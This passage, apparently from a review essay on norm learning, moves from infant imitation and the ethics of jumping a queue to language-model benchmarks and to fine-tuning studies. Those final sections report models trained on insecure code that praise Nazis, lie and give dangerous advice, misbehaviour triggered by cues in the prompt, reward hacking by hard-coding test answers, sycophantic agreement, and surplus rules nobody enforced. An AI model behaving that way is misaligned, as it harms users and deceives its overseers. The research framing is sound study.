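The familiar blanket is a problem for the reasoning account because most infants copied the adult even though her hands were just as full as before. Moritz Daum, who led the research group, says in the press release that this result rules out rational thinking as the reason for selective copying at this age. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from 15 infants. The distraction condition adds little, since with groups of this size 53% is statistically indistinguishable from both 71% and 29%.

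The memory study found no significant difference between its conditions, and the small difference it observed was in the opposite direction to the original effect. It had only ten infants in the visible-hands group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than the original.

In 2011 Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering, who was one of the original researchers, proposed another rival explanation. They suggested that infants copy an action if the demonstrator's posture resembles their own and the action has a visible effect. On this view, the blanket would matter because of how it makes the adult look, whatever the infant thinks of the adult's options. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that the 2011 results have other explanations.

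These accounts make different predictions about an infant who watches a parent carrying shopping push a door open with her hip. The sight is familiar, so it should not distract the infant much. If distraction explains the lamp results, the infant may therefore copy her and take this to be the way to open doors, when she only used her hip because her hands were full. If infants reason about constraints, the infant should use its hands.

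Even the infants who copied the head touch may have found it useful or fun without thinking that anyone ought to do it. To show that a child has inferred a norm, an experiment has to test how the child responds when someone else does things differently.

### From one action to a norm

Infants also seem to copy accidents less often than intentional actions. In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), 20 infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. She said "There!" after intentional actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

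Carpenter and colleagues conclude that infants may understand something about other people's intentions. The infants could instead have learned that "Woops!" usually accompanies an action that is best not copied. Either would help a norm learner discard a slip only if the demonstrator notices it and says so, and a nurse who forgets to wash her hands usually does neither.

Three-year-olds can infer a rule for everyone from a single deliberate action. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. An adult rummaged in a bag, took out an object and something to use as a tool, and laughed in surprise at each. She then moved the object in an arbitrary way, for example by pulling it towards her with a hooked branch. A puppet that had slept through this then returned and moved the object differently,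 in this case by laying the branch on top of it and pulling, with much the same result.

Some children saw the adult demonstrate the action for them. Others watched a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident, saying "Oops!" In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, to remove any hint that they had a proper use. Each child saw four actions, and the researchers counted how often the child protested at the puppet's way of doing them.

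| Average protests out of four | Objects from the adult's own bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Stranger acted on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Stranger acted by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists", meaning they see norms where there are none. The stranger had made up the action on the spot and didn't teach it to anyone. A child who objects when the puppet does it differently has learned a rule that is too strict.

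The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main statistical test combined the demonstrations with the stranger's deliberate actions and compared both with the accidents, so it doesn't establish the most surprising claim, that the stranger's deliberate actions alone led to more protest. Even after those actions, the children protested on only 28% of trials in the first experiment and 20% in the second. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to speak up.

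Some of the protests may also have been advice. The researchers counted instructions such as "Push it with this one!" as well as normative objections such as "You should not do it this way!" In a warm-up, the puppet had made obvious mistakes, and the researchers kept only children who had corrected or helped it. Schmidt and colleagues reply that if the warm-up had merely taught children to correct the puppet, they would have corrected it equally often in every condition. But after an accident, a child has no method to recommend, so a child who just wanted to help a clumsy puppet would also speak up more after a deliberate action.

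### Copying steps that do nothing

Children often copy steps that contribute nothing to the goal, which psychologists call over-imitation. If a child can't see how a device works, the copying may be ordinary causal learning, because any step before the result could have been necessary. It may also be social, if the child thinks the steps are how people around them do things.

Suppose the nurses on a ward always tap the soap dispenser twice before using it. A newcomer who copies them may be following a habit, getting round a faulty pump or obeying a norm. If she taps once and no soap comes out, the second tap was needed. If the soap comes out and a colleague tells her off, there is probably a norm. If nobody reacts, it was probably a habit.

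A newcomer who copies a pointless tap wastes a second. She does more harm if she starts correcting colleagues who skip it, because she then gives the next newcomer evidence that the tap is a norm. The orchard learners' useless ban on moving while facing east spread in a similar way.

Schmidt and colleagues expect children to infer a norm when an intentional action looks arbitrary and seems to be the point of the activity, but not from every intentional action. This makes purposeless habits especially easy to mistake for norms. When an action has an obvious practical purpose, that purpose is enough to explain it. A queue has both a familiar rule and a practical purpose, and adults consider more than the rule when they judge who may break it.

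### Twenty-five reasons to jump a queue

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people to judge, yes or no, whether it was acceptable to jump a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about one of three settings: a deli (12 scenarios), a single-person bathroom (7) or airport security (6). The person jumping the queue had a stated reason, such as having dropped a spoon, needing to vomit or having a flight in 20 minutes.

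Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the person jumping the queue would be, as well as the people at the front, middle and back of the line and everyone in it combined. They were then asked what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. A related study by the same group had 403 participants and added a classroom setting. Its scenarios varied the length of the delay, how badly off the person would be without jumping the queue, and whether jumping it went against the function of the line. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses this related study to test language models.

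Suppose five people are waiting at the deli and each takes two minutes to serve. A customer who has already bought soup drops his spoon and goes straight to the cashier for another, which takes ten seconds. People could judge him in at least four ways.

**Outcomes.** The man with the spoon saves ten minutes of waiting and delays five people by ten seconds each, or 50 seconds in total, so the benefit outweighs the harm. A newcomer who jumps the queue for a sandwich also saves ten minutes, but she delays the five others by two minutes each, so her gain equals their loss. Adding up waiting times therefore doesn't explain why ordinary queue-jumping is wrong. Counting only the harm to others would explain it, but would also count against the man with the spoon.

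The purpose of the line is to decide the order in which people can buy things. The man has already waited for his soup and isn't buying anything, so making him wait again would achieve little. A customer with diabetes who urgently needs sugar wants to buy something and hasn't waited, so she should join the back if we consider only the purpose of the line.

One way to judge whether someone may skip the line is to ask what would happen if everyone with the same reason did it, a test philosophers and psychologists call universalization. If everyone who dropped a spoon went to the front, the people in line would hardly notice, but a second queue might form there if everyone who wanted a soda did the same.

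**Agreement.** Each person in line loses ten seconds to the man with the spoon, but would save ten minutes if she dropped her own. She gains overall if she drops a spoon at least once for every 60 times someone else's delays her. People who expect to share the benefit and the cost roughly equally should therefore agree to the exception.

The table applies these tests to four of the scenarios. The verdicts are inferences from the tests, not results from the study, and rest on the assumption that the soda and the sugar also take ten seconds.

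| Customer wants | Outcomes | Purpose of the line | If everyone did it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new spoon | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Sugar, urgently | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| A soda | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Doubtful |
| A sandwich | No net effect | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The last two tests often give the same result, and Awad and colleagues use people's answers to the "everyone" question as a stand-in for agreement. But the results can differ. If the deli always served the quickest order first, the average wait would fall, but somebody who regularly buys lunch for a whole office would nearly always wait longest and might well refuse to agree to the rule.

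### What predicted permission

Approval varied by degrees across the scenarios, and a simple rule about who wants the main service could not explain the pattern. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people go beyond simple rules. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so an average of 60% could come from people who each have a sharp rule but disagree about what it is. Norm learners face the same ambiguity when they pool evidence from several demonstrators.

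Of all the estimates, the one of what would happen if everyone jumped the queue was most strongly related to whether people judged it permissible. The benefit to the person jumping the queue had no detectable effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that urgent need matters, although need may still matter if everyone with the same need would deserve the same treatment.

These relationships don't show that people used the estimates to reach their verdicts. The same participants gave both, and someone who already disapproves may guess that the consequences would be worse. Awad and colleagues found no difference between participants who estimated first and those who judged first. They suggest that people do the evaluation anyway when they judge, but the result is equally consistent with verdicts shaping the estimates.

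People also judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping in the other two settings. Awad and colleagues conclude that people may sometimes reach a verdict from the place alone. However, the reasons for jumping the queue also differed from place to place, so the airport scenarios may just have contained better or worse reasons.

They propose a three-layer network to combine these influences. The facts of the scenario affect a person's estimates, and both can affect the verdict. A direct link from the scenario to the verdict represents fast, rule-based judgment, while a path through the estimates represents slower reflection on whether to override the rule. The experiment did not measure how quickly people decided, so it supports the links better than it supports this account of fast and slow thinking.

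In the journal version of the study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) report that their network predicted participants' answers better than standard machine-learning methods, although elsewhere in the paper they claim this for only "most" of those methods. They give "no vehicles in the park" as an example of a rule that is both too strict and too loose. Read literally, it keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but admits drones.

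### Eight people and a well

Earlier work had tested universalization by telling people what would happen if others joined in. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) described a fishing village where a new hook would wipe out the fish if enough people used it. They report that adults' judgments fitted the logic of universalization and that children's showed a similar pattern. But in a real queue, people have to imagine for themselves what would happen if everyone ignored the rule.

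In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used short videos of a game to test how people judge someone who leaves a queue. The game built on a similar one in Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine's *Flexibility in moral cognition*. Eight characters line up to collect water and carry it to buckets, and one leaves the line and heads straight for the water. The 39 maps varied in the number of water sources and the amount of space around them. Forty-nine people rated how acceptable the character's action was. Another 50 estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave the line.

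Kwon and colleagues also calculated the answer to that second question by simulation:

1. Every character plans the shortest route to the water, treats the others as obstacles and plans again at each step. A little randomness prevents them from getting stuck.
2. The characters move in the order of the original line, so that two never enter the same square.
3. The program averages the total time saved or lost over five runs, compared with everyone staying in line.

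The simulation's results correlated at 0.84 with the second group's estimates. On one map, a narrow path leads to the only well, and a character slips in ahead of the line. This slightly harms some of the others but reduces total waiting time and improves equality. Consistent with the simulation, participants still judged it wrong, because things would go badly if everyone rushed for the path.

The full model combined the simulated answer with four measures of what happened when just one character left the line. Its predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average moral judgments. The table shows how well each measure predicted the judgments alone, how far the correlation fell without it, and how many participants seemed to use it.

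| Measure | Correlation alone | Full model without it | Participants using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone left the line | 0.65 | 0.84 | 64% |
| Total time saved | 0.73 | 0.85 | 51% |
| Places lost by others | −0.63 | 0.83 | 59% |
| Time lost by others | −0.67 | 0.88 | 31% |
| Gap between first and last to finish | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26% |

So universalization adds something that the outcomes of a single action miss, but it does not replace them. Total time saved was the best predictor on its own, and removing the places that others lost weakened the full model most. These differences are small for a comparison based on 39 maps, and the researchers fitted the models to the same judgments that they then predicted. (The paper's text calls all five measures significant, but its table does not mark time lost by others as such.)

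Kwon and colleagues separated the moral judgments from the estimates of what would happen if everyone broke the rule, which avoids one weakness of the deli study. They also found that these estimates changed with how well things went for the one character who left the line, even when the map stayed the same. People's estimates may therefore partly reflect what they have just seen. This could also explain some of the strong relationship in the deli study, which had no independent calculation to check the estimates against.

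The two studies also differ in who counts as "everyone". Awad and colleagues asked about everyone *in this situation*, such as everyone who drops a spoon, while Kwon and colleagues asked about everyone in the line. Almost any departure can seem harmless if the situation is described narrowly enough, since little would go wrong if everyone who dropped a blue spoon on a Tuesday jumped the queue. The description therefore has to leave out such irrelevant details, just as a learned exception has to cover more than the one penguin that prompted it.

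No participant in the water game condemned every departure from the line. Kwon and colleagues conclude that everybody recognises either exceptions to the rule or finer conditions on when it applies. In the second case, someone might think the rule is "do not get ahead of people who were there first". She would not object to a character who walks to an unused pond, because to her that character has not broken the rule. A learner whose rule is "stay in line" should then replace that rule instead of adding an exception.

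The word "acceptable" is ambiguous in a similar way. The rule may not apply to the man with the spoon, so that he owes the people in line nothing, or it may still apply with less force, as the promise did for the guest who missed a party to save a child. Asking participants whether he should apologise would help to distinguish these readings, but the queue studies did not ask this.

### When nobody states the reason

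A participant in the deli study reads that the customer has dropped his spoon, but a learner watching the scene sees only a man walk past five people and speak to the cashier. The learner may not see the spoon, and the man may be an impatient customer, a technician who has come to repair the oven, or somebody who didn't notice the line. The learner has to infer his reason before it can judge whether the reason is good enough.

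The water game comes closer to learning from demonstrations, because participants watch the departure and nobody explains it. But they know the motive, because they are told in the instructions that every character wants water as quickly as possible, and they know most of the consequences, because they can see the whole map. They also already know the rule about queues, which a norm learner has to find out.

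Adults' judgments could still help such a learner choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. In the library example, counting could not distinguish an exemption for medicine from one for red coats. A learner that knows why libraries ask people to leave their bags can estimate which exemption other visitors would accept. If it considers the medicine exemption 50 times as likely as the red-coat exemption before seeing either visitor, it should still favour the medicine exemption by 50 to 1 afterwards.

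A learner that treated every good reason as an exception would accept too many exceptions. A community may forbid something even when breaking the rule seems harmless, and the learner may have misunderstood what the rule is for. Such a learner would also miss exemptions whose reasons an outsider would not guess. The learner should therefore use its sense of which exceptions are reasonable to inform its initial estimates, and let sanctions and later behaviour overturn them.

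An experiment could combine the lamp and the queue. Participants would watch a video of the man walking to the front of the line, with the spoon visible on the floor for half of them and out of sight for the rest. Without explaining his behaviour, the researchers could then ask each participant why the man went to the front, whether he was allowed to, and what the deli's rule is.

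## Newcomers to a community: language models inferring hidden norms

Everyone in the queue studies already knew how a queue works. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead put language models, the programs behind chatbots, into communities whose norms they could not have met before, so the models had to work out each norm from what the members did and whom they punished.

In *NormGym*, a newcomer moves around a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 hidden norms is in force:

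| Kind of norm | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag that starts to the right |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door |

The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't rely on customs it picked up in training. An agent can physically break the norm, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks the agent for one step. One of the other agents also doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can watch that agent being sanctioned.

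The test has two phases:

1. **Learning.** The newcomer has 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm, with its confidence in that guess.
2. **Testing.** The final guess is now fixed. The newcomer makes three fresh visits to the café and three to another place, such as a bank or a library. On every visit, the shortest route would break the norm.

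A visit counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes both errands and never breaks the norm. Counting violations alone would reward a newcomer for standing still. A conventional reinforcement-learning program, trained separately on each norm with penalties for violations and collisions, waited on 55% of steps and achieved joint success on 8% of café visits. Without the penalties, it finished every errand, but its joint success was only 7%.

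### Learning a norm and following it

The table shows joint success on the café visits. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
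| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 84 of 150 visits when it had to infer the norm, but on only 14 when it was told the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. What the models learned mostly carried over to unfamiliar places, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51.3%. Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

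The human figure does not show that people are better than the models at inferring norms. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts, and NormGym reports only the best one. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. NormGym describes the human test as a check that people could solve the tasks, not an estimate of average ability.

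### Whose sanctions the models learned from

At every step, GPT-5.6 Sol also acted as a judge and scored how closely each model's written guess matched the true norm. The guesses of the stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although violations continued. They improved most after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. The human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally. (When 30 people reviewed a sample of the judge's scores, they agreed with 70% of them and disagreed with 14%.)

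In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without sanction, but the model revised its belief only after receiving a sanction itself.

Even if the model had thought that only one violation in ten is marked with a red cross, the chance of 173 violations in a row without a cross would be about one in 80 million. In NormGym every violation is marked, so a single unmarked move was enough to refute the belief.

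The way NormGym keeps records may explain part of the asymmetry. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt includes a written notice of the violation. The newcomer's written memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which it received a sanction. Other agents' sanctions appear only as crosses on the current picture, and the memory lists where those agents stood but not which of them had a cross. A model that does not write down another agent's violation at once will probably lose that information. Recording every agent's sanctions in the memory would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the models themselves.

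Evidence from group chats suggests that some models do learn from compliance. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated chats whose other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, backed down or changed its manner 84.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1, the weakest model. Models responded this way to 80% of direct rebukes but only 61% of mocking parodies, so a sanction may fail because the newcomer does not recognise it.

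Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often the other members had demonstrated the norm before a model first broke it. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more demonstrations were associated with fewer later breaches (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no detectable relationship.

These correlations do not prove that the demonstrations helped. A model sees more demonstrations the later it first breaks the norm, and it may break the norm late because the norm matches its usual manner. Across the six models, compliance was 99% when the group used informal address and 64% when it used formal address. An easy norm could therefore lead to both a late first breach and few later ones, although the other four models should then have shown the same effect.

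The two findings are compatible because NormGym measures how much the model's guess changes immediately after each event, while a demonstration may help only later, when the model has to work out why the group objected to something it did.

### Rules nobody was enforcing

The models' final guesses contained many surplus rules, as the orchard learner's did. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm. The judge classed 43% of its rules as spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it, and another 29% as restatements of the task instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partly correct. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added a required exit route and several forbidden areas.

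Claude Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, because the measure barely penalises rules that are too strict. One violation fails the whole visit, but a newcomer that walks round a harmless area still succeeds if it finishes within 100 steps. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of its errands in the café, so its unnecessary rules rarely stopped it from finishing. In a real café, somebody who avoided the doorways and the display for no reason might get in other people's way.

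NormGym also tests fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task. It fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and tests it on 17 norms that were not in its training data, with three café visits for each norm.

| Training task | Joint success |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 51 |
| Pick the norm from a list | 2 of 51 |
| Choose a permitted move | 1 of 51 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0 of 51 |
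| Choose moves and judge others | 7 of 51 |

Training did improve the skills. The model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53%, about the level of guessing, to 80%. But its guesses about the norm barely changed when it watched others. It had learned to assess a move when asked, but did not use that skill to learn a norm while running its errands. A larger model might do better, since this one started from zero.

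### A debate with a password

The other study, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can tell a norm from habits that nobody enforces. A group of agents debates difficult multiple-choice questions, and its members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm. If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, every member replies "No response."

The 48 norms concern the form of a message. Some require a star symbol, fewer than 30 words or a greeting at the start. Others involve invented words, such as "gramblix" as an opening or "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly watches the early debates and mostly takes part in the later ones.

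The newcomer is a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the two established members are copies of GPT-5 nano. When the newcomer had only a record of past debates, it rarely followed the norm, and replacing it with a version of Claude Sonnet made little difference. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* makes the message consistent with sample transcripts.
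- *Infer + Edit* describes the norm in words and then applies the description.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it rejected.
- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

Each design ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B. With no distracting habits in the group, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time on average, and the other two about 35% of the time. Inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase was fairly easy (61%), but using a word an exact number of times was hard (17%).

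### Copying the habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. The norm might be to include a lightning symbol, while members also used stars, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". A newcomer should copy only the lightning symbol.

Components that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The two designs that use information about sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied habits somewhat less. The written descriptions show that the problem was partly in how the components inferred the norm. In the lightning example, Theory of Mind described all four features as compulsory. In another case, where the norm was a star, Contrastive inferred the habit instead, that everyone must say "velmish".

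The comparison between copying and norm-following is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a message counts as copying if it contains any one of the three habits. If a component reproduced each feature half the time, independently, it would follow the norm in 50% of messages but copy at least one habit in 87.5%. A message can also count as copying because it happens to contain an ordinary word like "side".

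Copying everything may also be a sensible policy. An extra star does the newcomer almost no harm, while leaving out the wrong symbol loses it the group's help. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the component about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left for its answer.

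Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly every combination of design and model. For Gemma 4 31B, both fell by over 50% with all four designs. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the disadvantage, whereas children in earlier research copied pointless actions less when copying put them at a disadvantage.

This conclusion is plausible, especially as the drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most before. But it is inferred from the drop in performance, which could have other causes. A symbol is harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets, so a component might miss the norm even if it didn't copy the sonnets. Counting how many of the newcomer's messages contained the laborious habits would show whether it had copied them.

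### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to resist

NormGym reports a similar check with a more favourable result. It took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a shared habit that drew no sanctions, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, which both banned a door, and in one of these it mistook the pauses for part of the norm.

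The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

| | Community debate | NormGym check |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferring the norm | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the habit | Individual members | Everyone except the newcomer |
| Sanction | "No response." | Red cross on the agent that broke the norm |
| Cost of copying | A few words, unless the limit applies | Extra steps, or possibly the wrong exit |
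| What the score counts | Messages that contain any habit | Visits with both errands done and no violation |

GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at this, but among the models in the debate study, those that followed norms better tended to copy more, so a stronger model need not copy less. The NormGym check also began with norms the model had already mastered, where a distraction was least likely to mislead it.

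The scoring probably matters more. A newcomer that paused after every move for no reason would still achieve joint success if it finished in time, so a perfect score does not show that the model did not copy the habit. When the habit was using the same exit, the newcomer's errand already specified which door it had to use, so it had a good reason to ignore where the others went.

The instructions differed too. Direct Edit instructs the model to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a component that copies a habit is following its instructions. The other designs instruct the model to identify the norm, but Theory of Mind directs attention to small symbols and words that the members use and the newcomer does not, and a member's star fits that description. Theory of Mind also pools the members' replies without labelling who wrote each one, which makes it harder to notice that only one member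 uses the star.

That information could have solved the problem, because if one member never uses a star and the other still debates with her, stars are not compulsory. The newcomer could also leave out one feature at a time and see whether the group still answers. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs include a check on whether the group would have punished a message without a given feature.

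### Sanctions that are never wrong

Neither benchmark tests whether a model can tell a justified exception from an error. In NormGym, a red cross marks every violation and nothing else. The agent that doesn't know the norm makes errors, but the crosses label them, so the newcomer never has to decide whether a departure was a violation. In the debates, the established members all follow the norm, and the rule for refusing to answer has no exemptions. Both studies instead test whether a model can distinguish a norm from a habit. NormGym also tests whether a model gives up a wrong rule, as in the case of the 173 moves. Its designers acknowledge that real communities may give noisier feedback.

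Some of NormGym's norms contain conditions that could look like exceptions. Suppose a newcomer has seen only orange agents leave and believes that everyone must use the left door. A green agent that leaves by the bottom door without a cross then looks exempt, though it is following the part of the norm that applies to green agents. The newcomer can correct its rule by noticing the colour of the agent's shirt.

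Collisions produce the closest thing to an excused departure. When two agents end up on the same square, one may push the other onto a neighbouring square, and a push never counts as a violation. An agent can therefore land in a forbidden area without receiving a cross. A newcomer that ignored the push might wrongly conclude that the area was open to everyone. NormGym does not report whether any model made this mistake.

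The models relied mainly on sanctions they received themselves, which would handicap them more in a community whose rules have exceptions. A newcomer who isn't a doctor learns that doctors may use a closed road by seeing them use it unpunished, and unpunished behaviour was the evidence that changed the models' guesses least. A model scolded by mistake for a harmless act could also infer a ban that doesn't exist, even while everyone around it did the same thing freely.

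## Rule-breaking in training data: what fine-tuned language models conclude

The newcomers in the café and the debates could see the group punish some violations. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a language model no such signal, because it raises the probability of every answer in the examples, good or bad. If the examples break a rule, the model may learn only to break that rule in the same way, or it may learn something much broader.

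Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of the broader kind in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

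Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

The insecure answers were identical, so the difference must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that an assistant looks malicious when it slips flaws into a stranger's code, but not when it writes them for a teacher. The same reasoning applies to the adult who pressed the lamp with her head because her hands were full. If the hypothesis is right, the first model learned far too loose a rule, and the second treated the insecure code as a justified exception. But the experiment measured only the models' answers, and later work makes this interpretation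 harder to defend.

### How common the effect is

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the results, because those results were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others did once.

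The models also learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still no worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped early and kept at least 90% of the skill without detectable misalignment. But early stopping may not remove the problem entirely, since an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

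*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused emergent misalignment, and more strongly than training on insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because an obvious mistake looks less like an attempt to deceive.

### Errors that became conditions

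Bad examples can affect a fine-tuned language model even when good examples far outnumber them, whereas a learner with a noise tolerance can disregard occasional slips. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. In one version, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. For example, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip.

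The model had found the pattern in the bad examples, much as FOLD would have. But the presence of fish in a recipe does not justify adding poison, just as wearing a red coat does not justify keeping one's bag. The model also misbehaved outside recipes, so it had learned a condition for misbehaving in general.

The same thing happened, to a lesser extent, with the justified control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on the insecure code requested for legitimate reasons. They then used similar wording in the test questions, stating that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes.

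| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | With cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code, no reason given | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, reason given | No broad misalignment | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, reason given | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

When asked about gender roles in the classroom wording, one GPT-4.1 model replied that women belong in the kitchen, even though the wording stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. A model that had learned "insecure code is allowed when a teacher asks for it" would have had no reason to change its other answers, so the stated reason seems to have worked partly as a cue for bad behaviour in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost none of this, so the result may not hold for other models.

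### Requesting the behaviour during training

If requesting insecure code can stop it from harming a model's behaviour, developers could add such requests to the training data. Two papers from October 2025 independently tested this. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour before each training conversation, and left it out when they tested the model.

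The simplest example uses maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learns both habits when trained on these answers. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to every training example, it still learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment from all three, and the models still learned each dataset's narrow behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

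One of the three datasets contained no wrongdoing, only answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that the model still interprets these answers as malicious. If so, it can mistake a harmless oddity for a violation and then imitate the violation.

The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), used smaller open models. In one test, Qwen-2-7B was trained on programs that passed the visible test case by hard-coding its answer, a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how work is scored). When the training prompts included a request for code that would pass only that test, the model later hard-coded answers less often and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained without the request. With two of the four prompts tried, it did better than before training,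 even though every program it was trained on was hard-coded.

Another of their tests used only good examples, in which users proposed correct solutions to maths problems and the assistant agreed. Gemma 2B learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Its training data fitted both "agree with the user" and "agree with the user when she is right", just as stopping at a busy junction fits both "stop" and "give way". Most prompts saying the user was correct reduced the false agreement. Here the added reason was true, and it supplied the condition missing from the examples.

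The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

### Why a request might protect the model

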